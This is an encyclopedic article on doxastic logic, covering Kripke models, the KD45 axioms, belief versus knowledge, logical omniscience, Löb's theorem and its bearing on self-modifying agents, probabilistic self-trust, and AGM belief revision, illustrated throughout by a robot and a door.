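# Doxastic Logic and Belief in Artificial Agents

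## Belief as a logical operator

Doxastic logic, from the Greek *doxa* ("opinion" or "belief"), studies reasoning about belief. It is a modal logic, so it adds an operator that modifies whole sentences to the ordinary "not", "and" and "if". Other modal logics have operators for necessity, obligation or knowledge. Doxastic logic uses the operator B, where Bp means "the agent believes that p". Philosophers developed it to work out which beliefs are consistent with one another. Economists and computer scientists adopted it to describe players in a game, or processors that each see only part of a system. Researchers now also use its axioms to test language models.

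Medieval logicians already argued about the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) mentions a general system of epistemic rules in Ralph Strode's *Consequences* of 1387. Modern work began around 1950, and the logic of belief took its lasting shape in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Caie's *Doxastic Logic* credits Hintikka with starting the field. In Hintikka's account, a person's beliefs divide all the ways the world might be into those that fit the beliefs and those that conflict with them. The person believes p when p is true in all the possibilities that fit.

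### Worlds, accessibility and a closed door

The language starts from atomic sentences such as "the door is open", whose inner structure the logic ignores. If p and q are sentences, so are ¬p ("not p"), p ∧ q ("p and q"), p → q ("if p, then q") and Bp ("the agent believes that p"). B can therefore apply to a sentence that already contains B. BBp means "the agent believes that it believes that p", and B¬Bp means "the agent believes that it does not believe that p".

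To settle when such sentences are true, logicians use a Kripke model, named after the American logician Saul Kripke. It consists of a set of possible worlds, an accessibility relation R and a valuation. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every sentence under discussion is true or false. The relation links worlds to worlds: wRv means that an agent in world w has beliefs that leave v open. The valuation fixes which atomic sentences are true at which worlds. The rule for belief is then short:

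> Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that wRv.

Suppose a robot believes that a door is open. Let d be the sentence "the door is open". There are two worlds: w, the actual world, where the door is closed, and v, where it is open. From both worlds the robot considers only v possible, so the relation contains just two links, wRv and vRv.

Bd is true at w because d is true at v, the only world accessible from w. But d is false at w, so the robot has a false belief there. The model represents this without contradiction because the state of the door at w affects whether Bd is true at w only if w is accessible from itself. The robot also believes d at v, where d is true.

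The model leaves out how the robot came by its belief. A stuck sensor, an old map and a lie from a colleague would all produce the same two links. Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, makes the general point that anyone using such a model still has to explain what it means for one world to be accessible from another. On the most neutral reading, v is accessible when everything the agent believes is true at v. More ambitious modellers define accessibility in terms of something else. Pacuit prefers to rank worlds by how plausible the agent finds them, so that the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones.

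### Five axioms

Assumptions about how an agent's beliefs relate to one another correspond to conditions on the accessibility relation. In the table, p and q stand for any sentences, including sentences about belief.

| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading | Condition on the relation | Door model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (closure) | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | An agent that believes "if p, then q" and believes p also believes q | None: K holds in every Kripke model | Holds |
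| D (consistency) | Bp → ¬B¬p | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | Serial: from every world at least one world is accessible | Holds |
| 4 (positive introspection) | Bp → BBp | If the agent believes p, it believes that it believes p | Transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu | Holds |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If the agent does not believe p, it believes that it does not | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu | Holds |
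| T (truth) | Bp → p | What the agent believes is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself | Fails at w |

The door relation is serial, because v is accessible from both w and v. It is transitive, because the only two-step routes are w to v to v and v to v to v, and each has a direct link from its start to its end. It is Euclidean, because v is the only world accessible from either world, and v is accessible from itself. It is not reflexive, because w is not accessible from itself.

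At either world, the robot believes exactly the sentences that are true at v. K holds because q is true at v whenever p → q and p are. D holds because p and ¬p are never both true at v. For 4, suppose Bp is true at w. Then p is true at v, so Bp is also true at v, and BBp is true at w. For 5, suppose Bp is false at w. Then p is false at v, so ¬Bp is true at v, and B¬Bp is true at w. The same steps work from v. T fails, with d as the counterexample.

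D corresponds to seriality, the condition that every world has at least one accessible world. Suppose this condition holds and Bp is true at w. Then p is true at some world u accessible from w, so ¬p is false at u and B¬p is false at w, as D requires. Now suppose instead that some world has no accessible world. Every proposition is then vacuously true at all worlds accessible from it, so the agent believes every proposition there, including both p and ¬p, which violates D. If we erase the link from w to v, for example, the robot believes at w both that the door is open and that it is closed.

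Suppose that at w the robot considers only v possible, and at v only w. D still holds, but introspection fails. At w the robot believes that the door is open. At v, the only world it considers possible from w, it believes that the door is closed, so at w it wrongly believes that it believes the door is closed. Bd is true at w but BBd is false, which violates 4. B¬d and B¬B¬d are both false at w, which violates 5.

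KD45, the standard logic of belief, consists of propositional logic, the axioms K, D, 4 and 5, and the rule that the agent believes whatever is provable. Caie states the theorem that a formula is provable in KD45 exactly when it is true at every world of every model whose relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean.

The standard axioms are contested. Hintikka accepted 4 for belief but argued against 5 for knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places his view of belief nearest to KD4, which lacks negative introspection. One objection to 5 is that an agent that has never thought about a sentence does not believe it, but may have no view about its lack of belief. K is also problematic because, together with the rule about provable sentences, it yields logical omniscience, which is belief in every logical consequence of what one believes.

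How much these objections matter depends on what the logic is for. Caie distinguishes between describing actual agents, describing idealised ones, and setting a standard that agents must meet to be rational. For idealised agents, Caie sees no real dispute about whether KD45 is correct, since each choice of axioms defines an idealisation that may or may not be useful. The normative reading is more demanding and does not follow from the idealised one. For example, a perfect reasoner would presumably believe that it is a perfect reasoner, but an ordinary reasoner would be mistaken to believe this about itself.

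### Belief and knowledge

Nobody can know what is false, so the logic of knowledge keeps T. The usual system is S5, which has axioms K, T, 4 and 5 for a knowledge operator that is also written K, where Kp means "the agent knows that p". D follows from T, since every reflexive relation is serial. The relation in an S5 model is an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive), and it divides worlds into groups within which the agent cannot tell one world from another. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) explains that logicians typically weaken T to D for belief, which gives KD45.

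One way to define knowledge in terms of belief is as true belief. Another is to add links to the belief relation until it becomes an equivalence relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* uses a three-world model to show that these definitions give different results, though the two worlds of the door example are enough to show this. At v the robot truly believes that the door is open, so it knows this if knowledge is true belief. The second definition links w and v in both directions, so the robot cannot tell them apart and at v does not know that the door is open. The second result seems better, since the robot would have held the same belief had the door been closed.

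True belief also lacks negative introspection. At w the robot does not know that the door is open, because the door is closed. But at v, the only world the robot considers possible, its belief that the door is open is true, so at w it believes that it knows the door is open. It therefore cannot know that it does not know.

Putting S5 knowledge and KD45 belief into one logic causes a sharper problem. Suppose that knowing implies believing, and that whoever believes something believes that they know it, as seems natural for firm conviction. Pacuit derives a contradiction from a single false belief. With the robot at w, the argument runs:

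1. Bd and ¬d: the robot falsely believes that the door is open.
2. ¬Kd, by T for knowledge.
3. K¬Kd, by negative introspection for knowledge.
4. B¬Kd, because knowing implies believing.
5. BKd, from Bd, because believing implies believing that one knows.
6. The robot believes both Kd and ¬Kd, which D forbids.

Under these assumptions, no agent is ever wrong, and belief collapses into knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates this result to Kraus and Lehmann in 1986. It also reports a later finding by van der Hoek that giving up any one of four assumptions avoids the collapse: negative introspection for knowledge, consistency of belief, and the two bridging principles.

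The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives up negative introspection for knowledge. His survey of the field, Stalnaker (2016), in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, first appeared in 2006, and the system he proposed there is notable because it assumes so little about belief directly. Knowledge obeys K, T and 4. Belief obeys D and four principles that connect it to knowledge:

- Kp → Bp: what the agent knows, it believes.
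- Bp → KBp: if it believes p, it knows that it does.
- ¬Bp → K¬Bp: if it does not believe p, it knows that it does not.
- Bp → BKp: if it believes p, it believes that it knows p.

The second and third principles rest on the idea that an agent has direct access to its own beliefs, but not to the truth that knowledge also requires. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* derives the other axioms of KD45 as theorems. For axiom 4 for belief, Bp gives KBp, which gives BBp because knowledge implies belief. For axiom 5, ¬Bp gives K¬Bp, which gives B¬Bp for the same reason.

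Axiom K takes longer to derive, and the proof uses the central theorem of the system, Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp, which means that the agent believes p exactly when its knowledge does not rule out that it knows p. From left to right, Bp gives BKp, D turns this into ¬B¬Kp, and since the agent believes whatever it knows, ¬K¬Kp follows. From right to left, if the agent's knowledge does not rule out that it knows p, it does not rule out that it believes p either. But if the agent did not believe p, it would know that it did not, so it believes p.

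Suppose the agent believes both p and q. It knows that it believes p, so it believes p in every situation compatible with its knowledge. By the central theorem, it knows q in one of these situations. Since it also believes p there, a further situation is possible from there in which it knows p, and by positive introspection it still knows q. Axiom 4 for knowledge makes this further situation compatible with what the agent knew in the original situation. Its knowledge therefore does not rule out that it knows p ∧ q, so it believes p ∧ q. Axiom K follows by replacing q with p → q. If an agent believes p and p → q, some situation compatible with its knowledge is one in which it knows both and therefore knows q, so it believes q. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a longer proof that does not use positive introspection for knowledge. It also proves the converse result, that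 Stalnaker's system yields no theorems purely about belief beyond those of KD45.

The robot example fits this scheme if the knowledge relation has all the links of the belief relation plus one from w to itself. At w, the robot does not know that the door is open, because w is compatible with what it knows. But v is also compatible with what it knows at w, and at v the robot does know that the door is open. What the robot knows at w therefore does not rule out that it knows the door is open, and in this system that is equivalent to believing that the door is open.

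The bridging principles are disputed. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* singles out Bp → BKp as probably the most controversial. The principle suits conviction but not tentative opinion, because someone who believes that the shop is open, but would check before driving there, hardly believes that they know it. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that Stalnaker's principles look plausible only because "know" shifts between what the evidence in hand establishes and what further evidence could establish. It adds a third operator for what is knowable and defines belief from knowledge and knowability together. So the derivation shows that KD45 suits one strong kind of belief, but gives less support to KD45 as a logic of every attitude that people call belief.

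### One set of worlds, or several relations

For a single agent, KD45 reduces the belief state at a world w to a non-empty set of worlds, and the agent believes whatever is true in every world in the set. This set is R(w), the worlds accessible from w. Take any u in R(w). By transitivity, everything accessible from u is accessible from w. By the Euclidean condition, everything accessible from w is accessible from u. So R(u) and R(w) are the same set, and by seriality it is not empty. The robot's set is {v}. With one atomic sentence about a door, there are two worlds and three possible belief states: {v}, where the robot believes the door is open; {w}, where it believes the door is closed; and {w, v}, where it has no opinion. Two atomic sentences give four worlds and fifteen belief states.

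Every world in the set is accessible from itself, so Bp → p is true throughout the set for any p, and the agent therefore believes Bp → p. At w, the robot is wrong about the door but believes that it is not wrong. Löb's theorem shows that this kind of self-trust causes problems for agents that reason about their own reasoning.

With several agents, a single set is not enough, because each agent has beliefs about the others' beliefs. Each agent therefore gets its own operator and its own relation. For example, a technician standing beside the door can see whether it is open, so at each world she considers only that world possible. At w, where the door is closed, she believes that it is closed and that the robot believes it is open. The robot considers only v possible, where the door is open, so it believes that she agrees with it. Two relations on the same two worlds are enough to represent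 these beliefs. If the robot were unsure whether she had looked, the model would need two worlds in which the door is open, which would differ in what she believes but not in any physical fact under discussion.

A group's beliefs can lack properties that each member's beliefs have. Caie notes that distributed belief, roughly what follows from everyone's beliefs pooled together, can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. At w the robot considers only v possible and the technician considers only w possible, so their pooled beliefs rule out every world. Common belief, in which everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on, can lack negative introspection. It is a common belief at v, but not at w, that the door is open. Because the robot at w considers only v possible, it believes that this common belief exists, so it is not a common belief at w that the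 common belief is missing.

Nesting also makes the logic harder to compute with. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that deciding whether some KD45 model makes a formula true is NP-complete for one agent, as in propositional logic, and PSPACE-complete for two or more. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes.

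### Degrees of belief

A set of worlds shows which possibilities an agent has ruled out, but not how likely the agent considers the rest. A robot that is almost sure the door is open and one that thinks this only slightly more likely than not may both have the set {w, v}. Three further notions capture this difference.

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. A robot with credence 0.9 in "the door is open" is nearly certain of it, and one with credence 0.5 considers the door as likely to be open as not.

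Coherence plays the same role for credences as consistency does for all-or-nothing beliefs. An agent's credences are coherent when they fit at least one probability distribution. For example, credences of 0.9 in "the door is open" and 0.3 in "the door is closed" are incoherent, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1 and these add up to 1.2. Lowering the second credence to 0.1 would make them coherent. Caie compares Kripke models to the probability functions in Bayesian views of rationality. On those views, the probability functions are the permissible states of credence, and the Kripke models of a given class might similarly be the permissible states of belief.

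An agent is well calibrated when its confidence in its beliefs matches how often they are true. Suppose the robot assigns credence 0.8 to "this door is open" at each of 100 doors. If about 80 of them are open, it is well calibrated at that level, but if only 55 are, it is overconfident. Its credences can be coherent even when it is overconfident, as they are if it assigns 0.2 to "closed" at every door. Similarly, its belief at w that the door is open satisfies every axiom of KD45 even though the door is closed.

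## Three limits on the ideal believer: deduction, self-reference and contrary evidence

An agent that obeys KD45 can be wrong about the door, but it never misses a consequence of what it believes. Two parts of the logic produce this result: axiom K, and the rule that the agent believes whatever is provable. Logicians call the rule necessitation: if φ is a theorem, so is Bφ. Suppose that r follows logically from p and q together, so that p → (q → r) is a theorem, and that the agent believes both p and q. Then:

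1. B(p → (q → r)), by necessitation.
2. Bp → B(q → r), from 1 by K.
3. B(q → r), from 2 and Bp.
4. Bq → Br, from 3 by K.
5. Br, from 4 and Bq.

More premises only add steps, and with no premises the agent believes every theorem. A Kripke model gives the same result without these steps, because r is true in every world where p and q are. If p and q are true in every accessible world, r is too. An agent that believed the rules of chess would therefore have the right belief about whether White can force a win, because the rules determine the answer.

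Logical omniscience also makes it impossible to model an agent that has two conflicting beliefs but has never compared them. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the agent would believe everything. Axiom D, which requires beliefs to be consistent, rules this agent out. Dropping D allows the agent, but it still believes everything.

One defence is to read the operator more weakly. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, attributes to Hintikka a reading on which "the agent knows p" means that the agent could come to know p from what it knows now. If Bp similarly means that p follows from the agent's beliefs, omniscience is harmless. But the logic then describes what the agent is committed to, and predicting its answers or actions requires a different notion of belief.

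### What it costs to be omniscient

For one agent, deciding whether a formula has a KD45 model is NP-complete, like the same problem in propositional logic, because small models are enough. All the worlds in such a model can share one set of accessible worlds. For each false subformula Bψ, that set needs one world where ψ is false. The other accessible worlds can be removed, as long as at least one remains. So if a formula with ten belief operators has a model, it has one with at most eleven worlds, and a proposed model of that size can be checked quickly.

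Nesting makes no difference here, because an introspective agent's beliefs about its own beliefs can be rewritten without nesting. Yamada (2026) lists the equivalences for this in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. For example, BBp reduces to Bp, and B(Bp ∨ q) reduces to Bp ∨ Bq. The robot's beliefs about the technician's beliefs about the robot do not reduce in this way. Models for several agents can need exponentially many worlds, though a program can explore them one branch at a time with modest memory.

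The problem is NP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for several. These classes describe its difficulty relative to other problems, not its running time. A polynomial-time method for the single-agent case exists if and only if P = NP, which is an open question. However, an agent whose beliefs satisfied KD45 would have solved every instance of a problem for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

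Even with unlimited computing power, the robot could fail to believe what follows from its beliefs. Suppose it counts as believing any sentence to which it gives a credence of at least 0.95, and it has credence 0.99 in each of 100 independent sentences of the form "door n is open". It then believes each sentence, and by K and necessitation it should also believe that all 100 doors are open, but its credence in that is only about 0.37. A believer of this kind therefore violates K, and it seems right to do so.

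### Weaker kinds of belief

Hector Levesque's 1984 paper *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* separates what an agent explicitly believes from what follows from those beliefs. Implicit belief is still closed under logical consequence. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced worlds with situations, which can support a sentence's truth, its falsity, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes p when every situation it leaves open supports the truth of p.

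Suppose the robot explicitly believes d, "the door is open", and d → c, "if the door is open, the corridor is cold". The conditional amounts to ¬d ∨ c. A situation that supports both the truth and the falsity of d supports both beliefs without supporting c, so the robot need not believe that the corridor is cold. It also need not believe d ∨ ¬d, because some situations support neither d nor ¬d. Levesque also showed that this weaker notion of belief can be computed efficiently. If the beliefs and the query are both in conjunctive normal form (an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of atomic sentences and their negations), the time needed grows with the product of their lengths.

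However, the account explains missed inferences strangely. Any situation that supports d and ¬d ∨ c supports either c or the contradiction d ∧ ¬d. So the robot can fail to conclude c only if it allows for a situation in which the door is both open and not open. People usually miss a consequence because they aren't thinking about it. *Levesque - belief and awareness*, a survey page from Oxford's computer science department, lists further objections: the logic has no quantifiers and no beliefs about beliefs, and situations are more obscure than worlds.

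*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985; full version 1988) extended Levesque's logic to several agents and nested beliefs, and added two new logics. The logic of awareness keeps KD45 for implicit belief and gives each agent, at each world, a set of sentences it is aware of. The agent explicitly believes p when it implicitly believes p and is aware of p. If "the corridor is cold" (c) is missing from the robot's awareness set, the robot can explicitly believe d and d → c but not c.

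This also meets the objection to axiom 5 about sentences that the agent has never considered, since explicit belief need not obey the axiom. "Awareness" can mean having the relevant concepts, or being able to work out a sentence in the time available, and the choice matters. Suppose that awareness depends only on vocabulary, so that a robot that understands "door" and "cold" is aware of every sentence built from them. Then it explicitly believes every consequence of its beliefs that it can express in those words, and K holds again. To model a slow reasoner, the modeller has to choose the awareness set almost sentence by sentence, and the logic offers no guidance on which sentences to include. (More recent work also uses "awareness" for something else: Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, treat awareness of another agent's presence as a form of knowledge.)

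Adding awareness does not allow an agent to hold contradictory beliefs, because its implicit beliefs still obey D. Fagin and Halpern proposed a logic of local reasoning that does allow them, by treating an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own beliefs. The agent has several sets of worlds instead of one, and believes p if p is true throughout at least one of them. A robot might have one set based on its camera, in which the door is open, and another based on its map, in which the door is closed. It believes d and believes ¬d, but it does not believe d ∧ ¬d, because the conjunction is not true throughout any set. Within each set, the agent is still logically omniscient.

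The most permissive remedy is to let impossible worlds be accessible, an idea Hintikka defended in 1975. The modeller assigns truth values directly to sentences at an impossible world, so p ∧ q can be true there even if p is false. Any collection of beliefs then has a model, so the approach can represent any failure of deduction but puts no logical constraints on what an agent believes.

| Can the agent believe … | p and p → q, but not q? | p and ¬p, but not everything? | p and q, but not p ∧ q? | less than every tautology? |
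|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD45 | No | No | No | No |
| Levesque's explicit belief | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Awareness | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impossible worlds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent cannot draw every obvious inference and miss only the difficult ones, because a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. If the agent's beliefs are closed under each kind of step, they are closed under the whole chain, and the agent is logically omniscient again. Accounting for time seems to avoid this, since an agent may be able to take any single step without having taken all of them. Perlis (1988) similarly complains in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that S5 and similar systems describe belief in a timeless world without processes, mistakes or new information.

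### An agent that believes it is never wrong

Omniscience is an idealisation that one might accept for some purposes. Self-reference is a worse problem because it can make the axioms contradict one another. The problem starts with the self-trust built into KD45, where the agent believes Bp → p for every p. This belief follows from the axioms alone, by a proof with two cases.

- Suppose Bp. The sentence p → (Bp → p) is a tautology, so the agent believes it by necessitation. By K, since it believes p, it also believes Bp → p.
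- Suppose ¬Bp. By axiom 5, B¬Bp. The sentence ¬Bp → (Bp → p) is also a tautology, so by necessitation and K the agent again believes Bp → p.

The American logician Raymond Smullyan called a reasoner that trusts itself in this way conceited.

Smullyan (1987), in *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, grades reasoners by how much they believe about their own reasoning:

- A type 1 reasoner believes every tautology, and believes q whenever it believes p and p → q.
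- A type 2 reasoner is also aware of this closure. It believes every sentence of the form (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq.
- A type 3 reasoner also believes Bp whenever it believes p.
- A type 4 reasoner also believes that it does this. It believes Bp → BBp for every p.

K, 4 and necessitation together make an agent a type 4 reasoner. Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if for every p there is a sentence q such that it believes q ↔ (Bq → p). In effect, q states "if I believe this sentence, then p". The German logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems in 1955 that has the following form for reasoners:

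> If a reflexive type 4 reasoner believes Bp → p, it believes p.

Each line of the proof is something that the reasoner believes.

1. Bp → p, by assumption.
2. q ↔ (Bq → p), because the reasoner is reflexive.
3. Bq → B(Bq → p), from 2. The reasoner believes q → (Bq → p) and believes that it believes this, so it concludes that if it believes q, it believes Bq → p.
4. Bq → (BBq → Bp), from 3, because it believes that its beliefs are closed.
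5. Bq → BBq, because it is of type 4.
6. Bq → Bp, from 4 and 5.
7. Bq → p, from 6 and 1.
8. q, from 7 and 2.
9. Bq, from 8, because it believes that it believes what it believes.
10. p, from 7 and 9.

The proof works for any proposition p. If p is "the moon is made of cheese", a reasoner that believes "if I believe p, then p is true" ends up believing that the moon is made of cheese.

Suppose an agent with K, 4, 5 and necessitation is also reflexive. It believes Bp → p for every p, as the two cases show, so by Löb's theorem it believes every p. It therefore believes both p and ¬p, which violates D.

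The inconsistency remains even without negative introspection. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p. D implies ¬B⊥, "the agent does not believe a contradiction", so by necessitation the agent believes ¬B⊥. But ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem the agent also believes ⊥. Ahrenbach calls this the "consistency disaster", and it needs only K, D, 4 and necessitation. It is the doxastic version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In Smullyan's version of that theorem, a consistent Gödelian system of type 4 cannot prove its own consistency.

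### Why KD45 survives

The door model satisfies every axiom of KD45, so the axioms cannot contradict one another. They remain consistent because the language does not provide, for every p, a sentence q such that q ↔ (Bq → p) is a theorem. The door model shows how such a sentence could cause a contradiction. Let p be "the door is closed", which is false at v, the only world the robot considers possible. Then Bq → p is equivalent to ¬Bq at v, so q is true there exactly when Bq is false. But since v is the only accessible world, Bq is true at v exactly when q is, so q would have to be true at v exactly when it is false. If p is instead "the door is open", q is true at v and no contradiction arises.

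Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents must include such sentences, because people can think about them, and points out that logicians already use self-referential definitions for common knowledge. The comparison is weak. Common knowledge of p amounts to "everyone knows that p is true and that this is common knowledge", where the self-reference is never under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional. Definitions of this kind always have a solution in a Kripke model. In Löb's sentence, q occurs in the "if" part, and this rules out a consistent truth value at v.

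The better argument is about expressive power. B is an operator, which attaches to a sentence. One could instead use a predicate, Bel, which attaches to the name of a sentence, as in Bel('the door is open'). A theory that contains basic arithmetic can encode sentences as numbers and represent the substitution of one expression for another in a sentence. This lets us construct, for any p, a sentence equivalent to "if I believe this sentence, then p".

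The American philosopher Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 what follows for belief. Perlis presents the result as four conditions on an agent that believes a suitable theory of arithmetic:

- If it believes p, it believes that it believes p.
- It believes that if it believes p, then p.
- It believes every valid sentence.
- If it believes p → q and believes p, it believes q.

Any agent that meets these conditions believes every sentence. KD45 has a counterpart of each condition, so its belief operator cannot be directly replaced with a predicate. Richard Montague had proved a similar result for knowledge in 1963, and many researchers took the two results as a reason to prefer operators to predicates.

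Perlis disagrees, arguing that the operator avoids inconsistency only because the language around it can express so little. A speaker can say "if you had used 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood", so a language for common-sense reasoning should be able to describe such substitutions. Perlis shows that adding this ability to S5 makes the operator version inconsistent as well, even with restrictions on the truth predicate that keep ordinary first-order theories consistent. The proof uses axiom T, so it applies to knowledge, but Thomason's result covers belief. The consistency of KD45 therefore gives little assurance of consistency for an agent that stores sentences as strings and can quote and edit them.

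To repair the problem, Ahrenbach gives up both introspection axioms, 4 and 5. Belief keeps K, D and necessitation. Stalnaker's principle says that whoever believes p also believes that they know p. Ahrenbach requires only that whoever believes p does not believe that they do not know p. Axiom 5 must be dropped along with 4 because 4 follows from 5 and the other axioms.

This helps with belief. In the model from the first section, where the robot considers only v possible at w and only w possible at v, both introspection axioms fail, and the sentence "the robot does not believe this sentence" can be true at w and false at v without contradiction. But Ahrenbach's system also contains a knowledge operator with axiom T and necessitation, which are enough for Montague's argument. Take a sentence k equivalent to ¬Kk, "the agent does not know this sentence". By T, Kk implies k, and k implies ¬Kk,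 so ¬Kk is provable. Since ¬Kk is equivalent to k, k is provable too, and necessitation gives Kk, which contradicts ¬Kk. The system avoids Löb's theorem, but it is still inconsistent if it really contains self-referential sentences.

Perlis looks for the remedy in how an agent forms beliefs about itself. If an agent with exactly two beliefs comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", it now has three, so the new belief is false. "I have at least two beliefs" would have stayed true. On this view, an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs describe a slightly earlier state of the agent, and paradox arises when a theory treats them as describing its current state.

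### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem became a practical concern in research on agents that modify themselves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building highly similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile.

Suppose a robot opens a door only when it has proved, in some formal system, that doing so is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. To approve the successor in advance, the robot must prove that whenever the successor proves an opening safe, the opening is safe. This has the form Bp → p, where B means "the system proves" and p means "the opening is safe". By Löb's theorem, the system proves Bp → p only when it also proves p. The robot can check a particular proof that the successor shows it and accept the conclusion, but it cannot approve the general policy of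 acting on such proofs at doors that neither of them has seen.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The robot could approve a successor that used a weaker system, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the systems would get weaker with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they say these only partly address the underlying puzzle.

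The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent need not look for this trust inside its logic, because any agent that acts on its proofs already believes, outside the logic, that the logic is sound. This describes human mathematicians well. But if a machine chooses its actions by proof, a belief outside the proof system has no effect on what it does. If a designer adds the belief as an axiom, this creates a stronger system, and the same question arises about its soundness.

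Löb's theorem can also be used to show that two programs will cooperate. Ahrenbach mentions work by Barasz and colleagues (2014) on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both programs would find it and cooperate. Their proof system can prove this conditional, which has the form Bp → p, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate.

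### Trust in degrees

Another approach is to replace proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz considered an agent that assigns a credence P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. They required the agent to know its own credences to any desired precision:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1, for all rational numbers a and b.

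They proved that coherent credences with this property exist. The self-referential sentence g, which is equivalent to "my credence in g is below 0.5", shows how these credences avoid the paradox.

- If P(g) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this. It would then be certain of g, so P(g) would be 1.
- If P(g) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that g is false, so P(g) would be 0.

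Both cases are contradictory, so P(g) is exactly 0.5. The agent is certain that its credence in g lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and in every smaller interval around 0.5. But it thinks there is only a 50% chance that its credence is strictly below 0.5. If it knew its credence exactly, it would be certain that the credence was not below 0.5, and therefore that g is false, and the contradiction would return. Introspection is consistent here because the agent allows an error margin, however small, in its beliefs about its own credence.

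The proof shows only that such credences exist. No program can compute coherent credences that give probability 1 to every provable sentence of a language with arithmetic and 0 to every refutable one. Logical induction, a later method, computes credences that approach these over time.

A consistent set of credences also does not show when an agent should hand over to a successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but note that he did not prove that such agents would preserve their own design. They sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence.

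### When the door turns out to be closed

So far, the agent's evidence has stayed the same. The simplest way to represent learning in a Kripke model is to delete the worlds that the new information rules out. If the robot has no opinion about the door, its set of accessible worlds is {w, v}. Learning that the door is closed deletes v and leaves {w}, so the robot now believes that the door is closed.

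But the robot in the original example believes that the door is open, so its set is {v}. If it correctly learns that the door is closed, deleting v leaves the set empty. The robot then believes every sentence, including that the door is open, and D fails. Yamada states that deletion preserves KD45 only if the new information is true at the actual world and at some accessible world, which means the agent must not already believe the opposite. Knowledge avoids this problem because axiom T makes the actual world always accessible, and true information never removes it.

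The solution is to keep the worlds that the agent believes are not actual and rank all the worlds by plausibility, as Pacuit prefers. If v has rank 0 and w has rank 1, where a lower rank means greater plausibility, the robot still believes that the door is open, because v is the most plausible world. When it learns that the door is closed, it moves to w, the most plausible world where that is true. Its beliefs stay consistent as long as some world fits the information, because there is a most plausible world among those that fit.

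With more worlds, the ranking also determines which other beliefs the agent gives up. Suppose the robot believes that the door is open and that its sensor works, and ranks the four possibilities in this order, starting with the most plausible:

1. open, sensor working
2. closed, sensor working
3. open, sensor broken
4. closed, sensor broken

If the technician tells the robot that the door is closed, it moves to the second possibility and still trusts its sensor, since someone may have shut the door after the last reading. If the second and fourth possibilities were swapped, it would conclude that the sensor was broken. Both responses are consistent with the evidence, so which one the robot gives depends only on the ranking.

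The standard theory of such changes is AGM, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences S that contains all its own consequences, and places conditions on S * p, the set that results from revising S by p. The main ones are:

- Success: S * p contains p.
- Consistency: S * p is consistent unless p is itself a contradiction.
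- Minimal change: if S does not contain ¬p, then S * p consists of S, p and whatever follows from them.
- Conjunctions: if S * p does not contain ¬q, then revising S by p ∧ q has the same result as revising by p and then adding q.

(The conditions on minimal change and conjunctions each combine two of AGM's postulates, and the full list also requires logically equivalent inputs to have the same effect.) Deleting worlds meets every condition except consistency. Ranking meets them all, and in 1988 Adam Grove proved that every way of revising beliefs that satisfies AGM corresponds to choosing the most plausible worlds in some ranking.

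AGM deals with cases where old and new information concern the same state of affairs, not cases where something has changed. Suppose the robot believes that at least one of two doors is open, without knowing which. If it learns that the left door has been closed all along, it should conclude that the right one is open. If it sees someone shut the left door now, it should conclude nothing about the right one. Researchers call the second kind of case "updating" and give it different rules.

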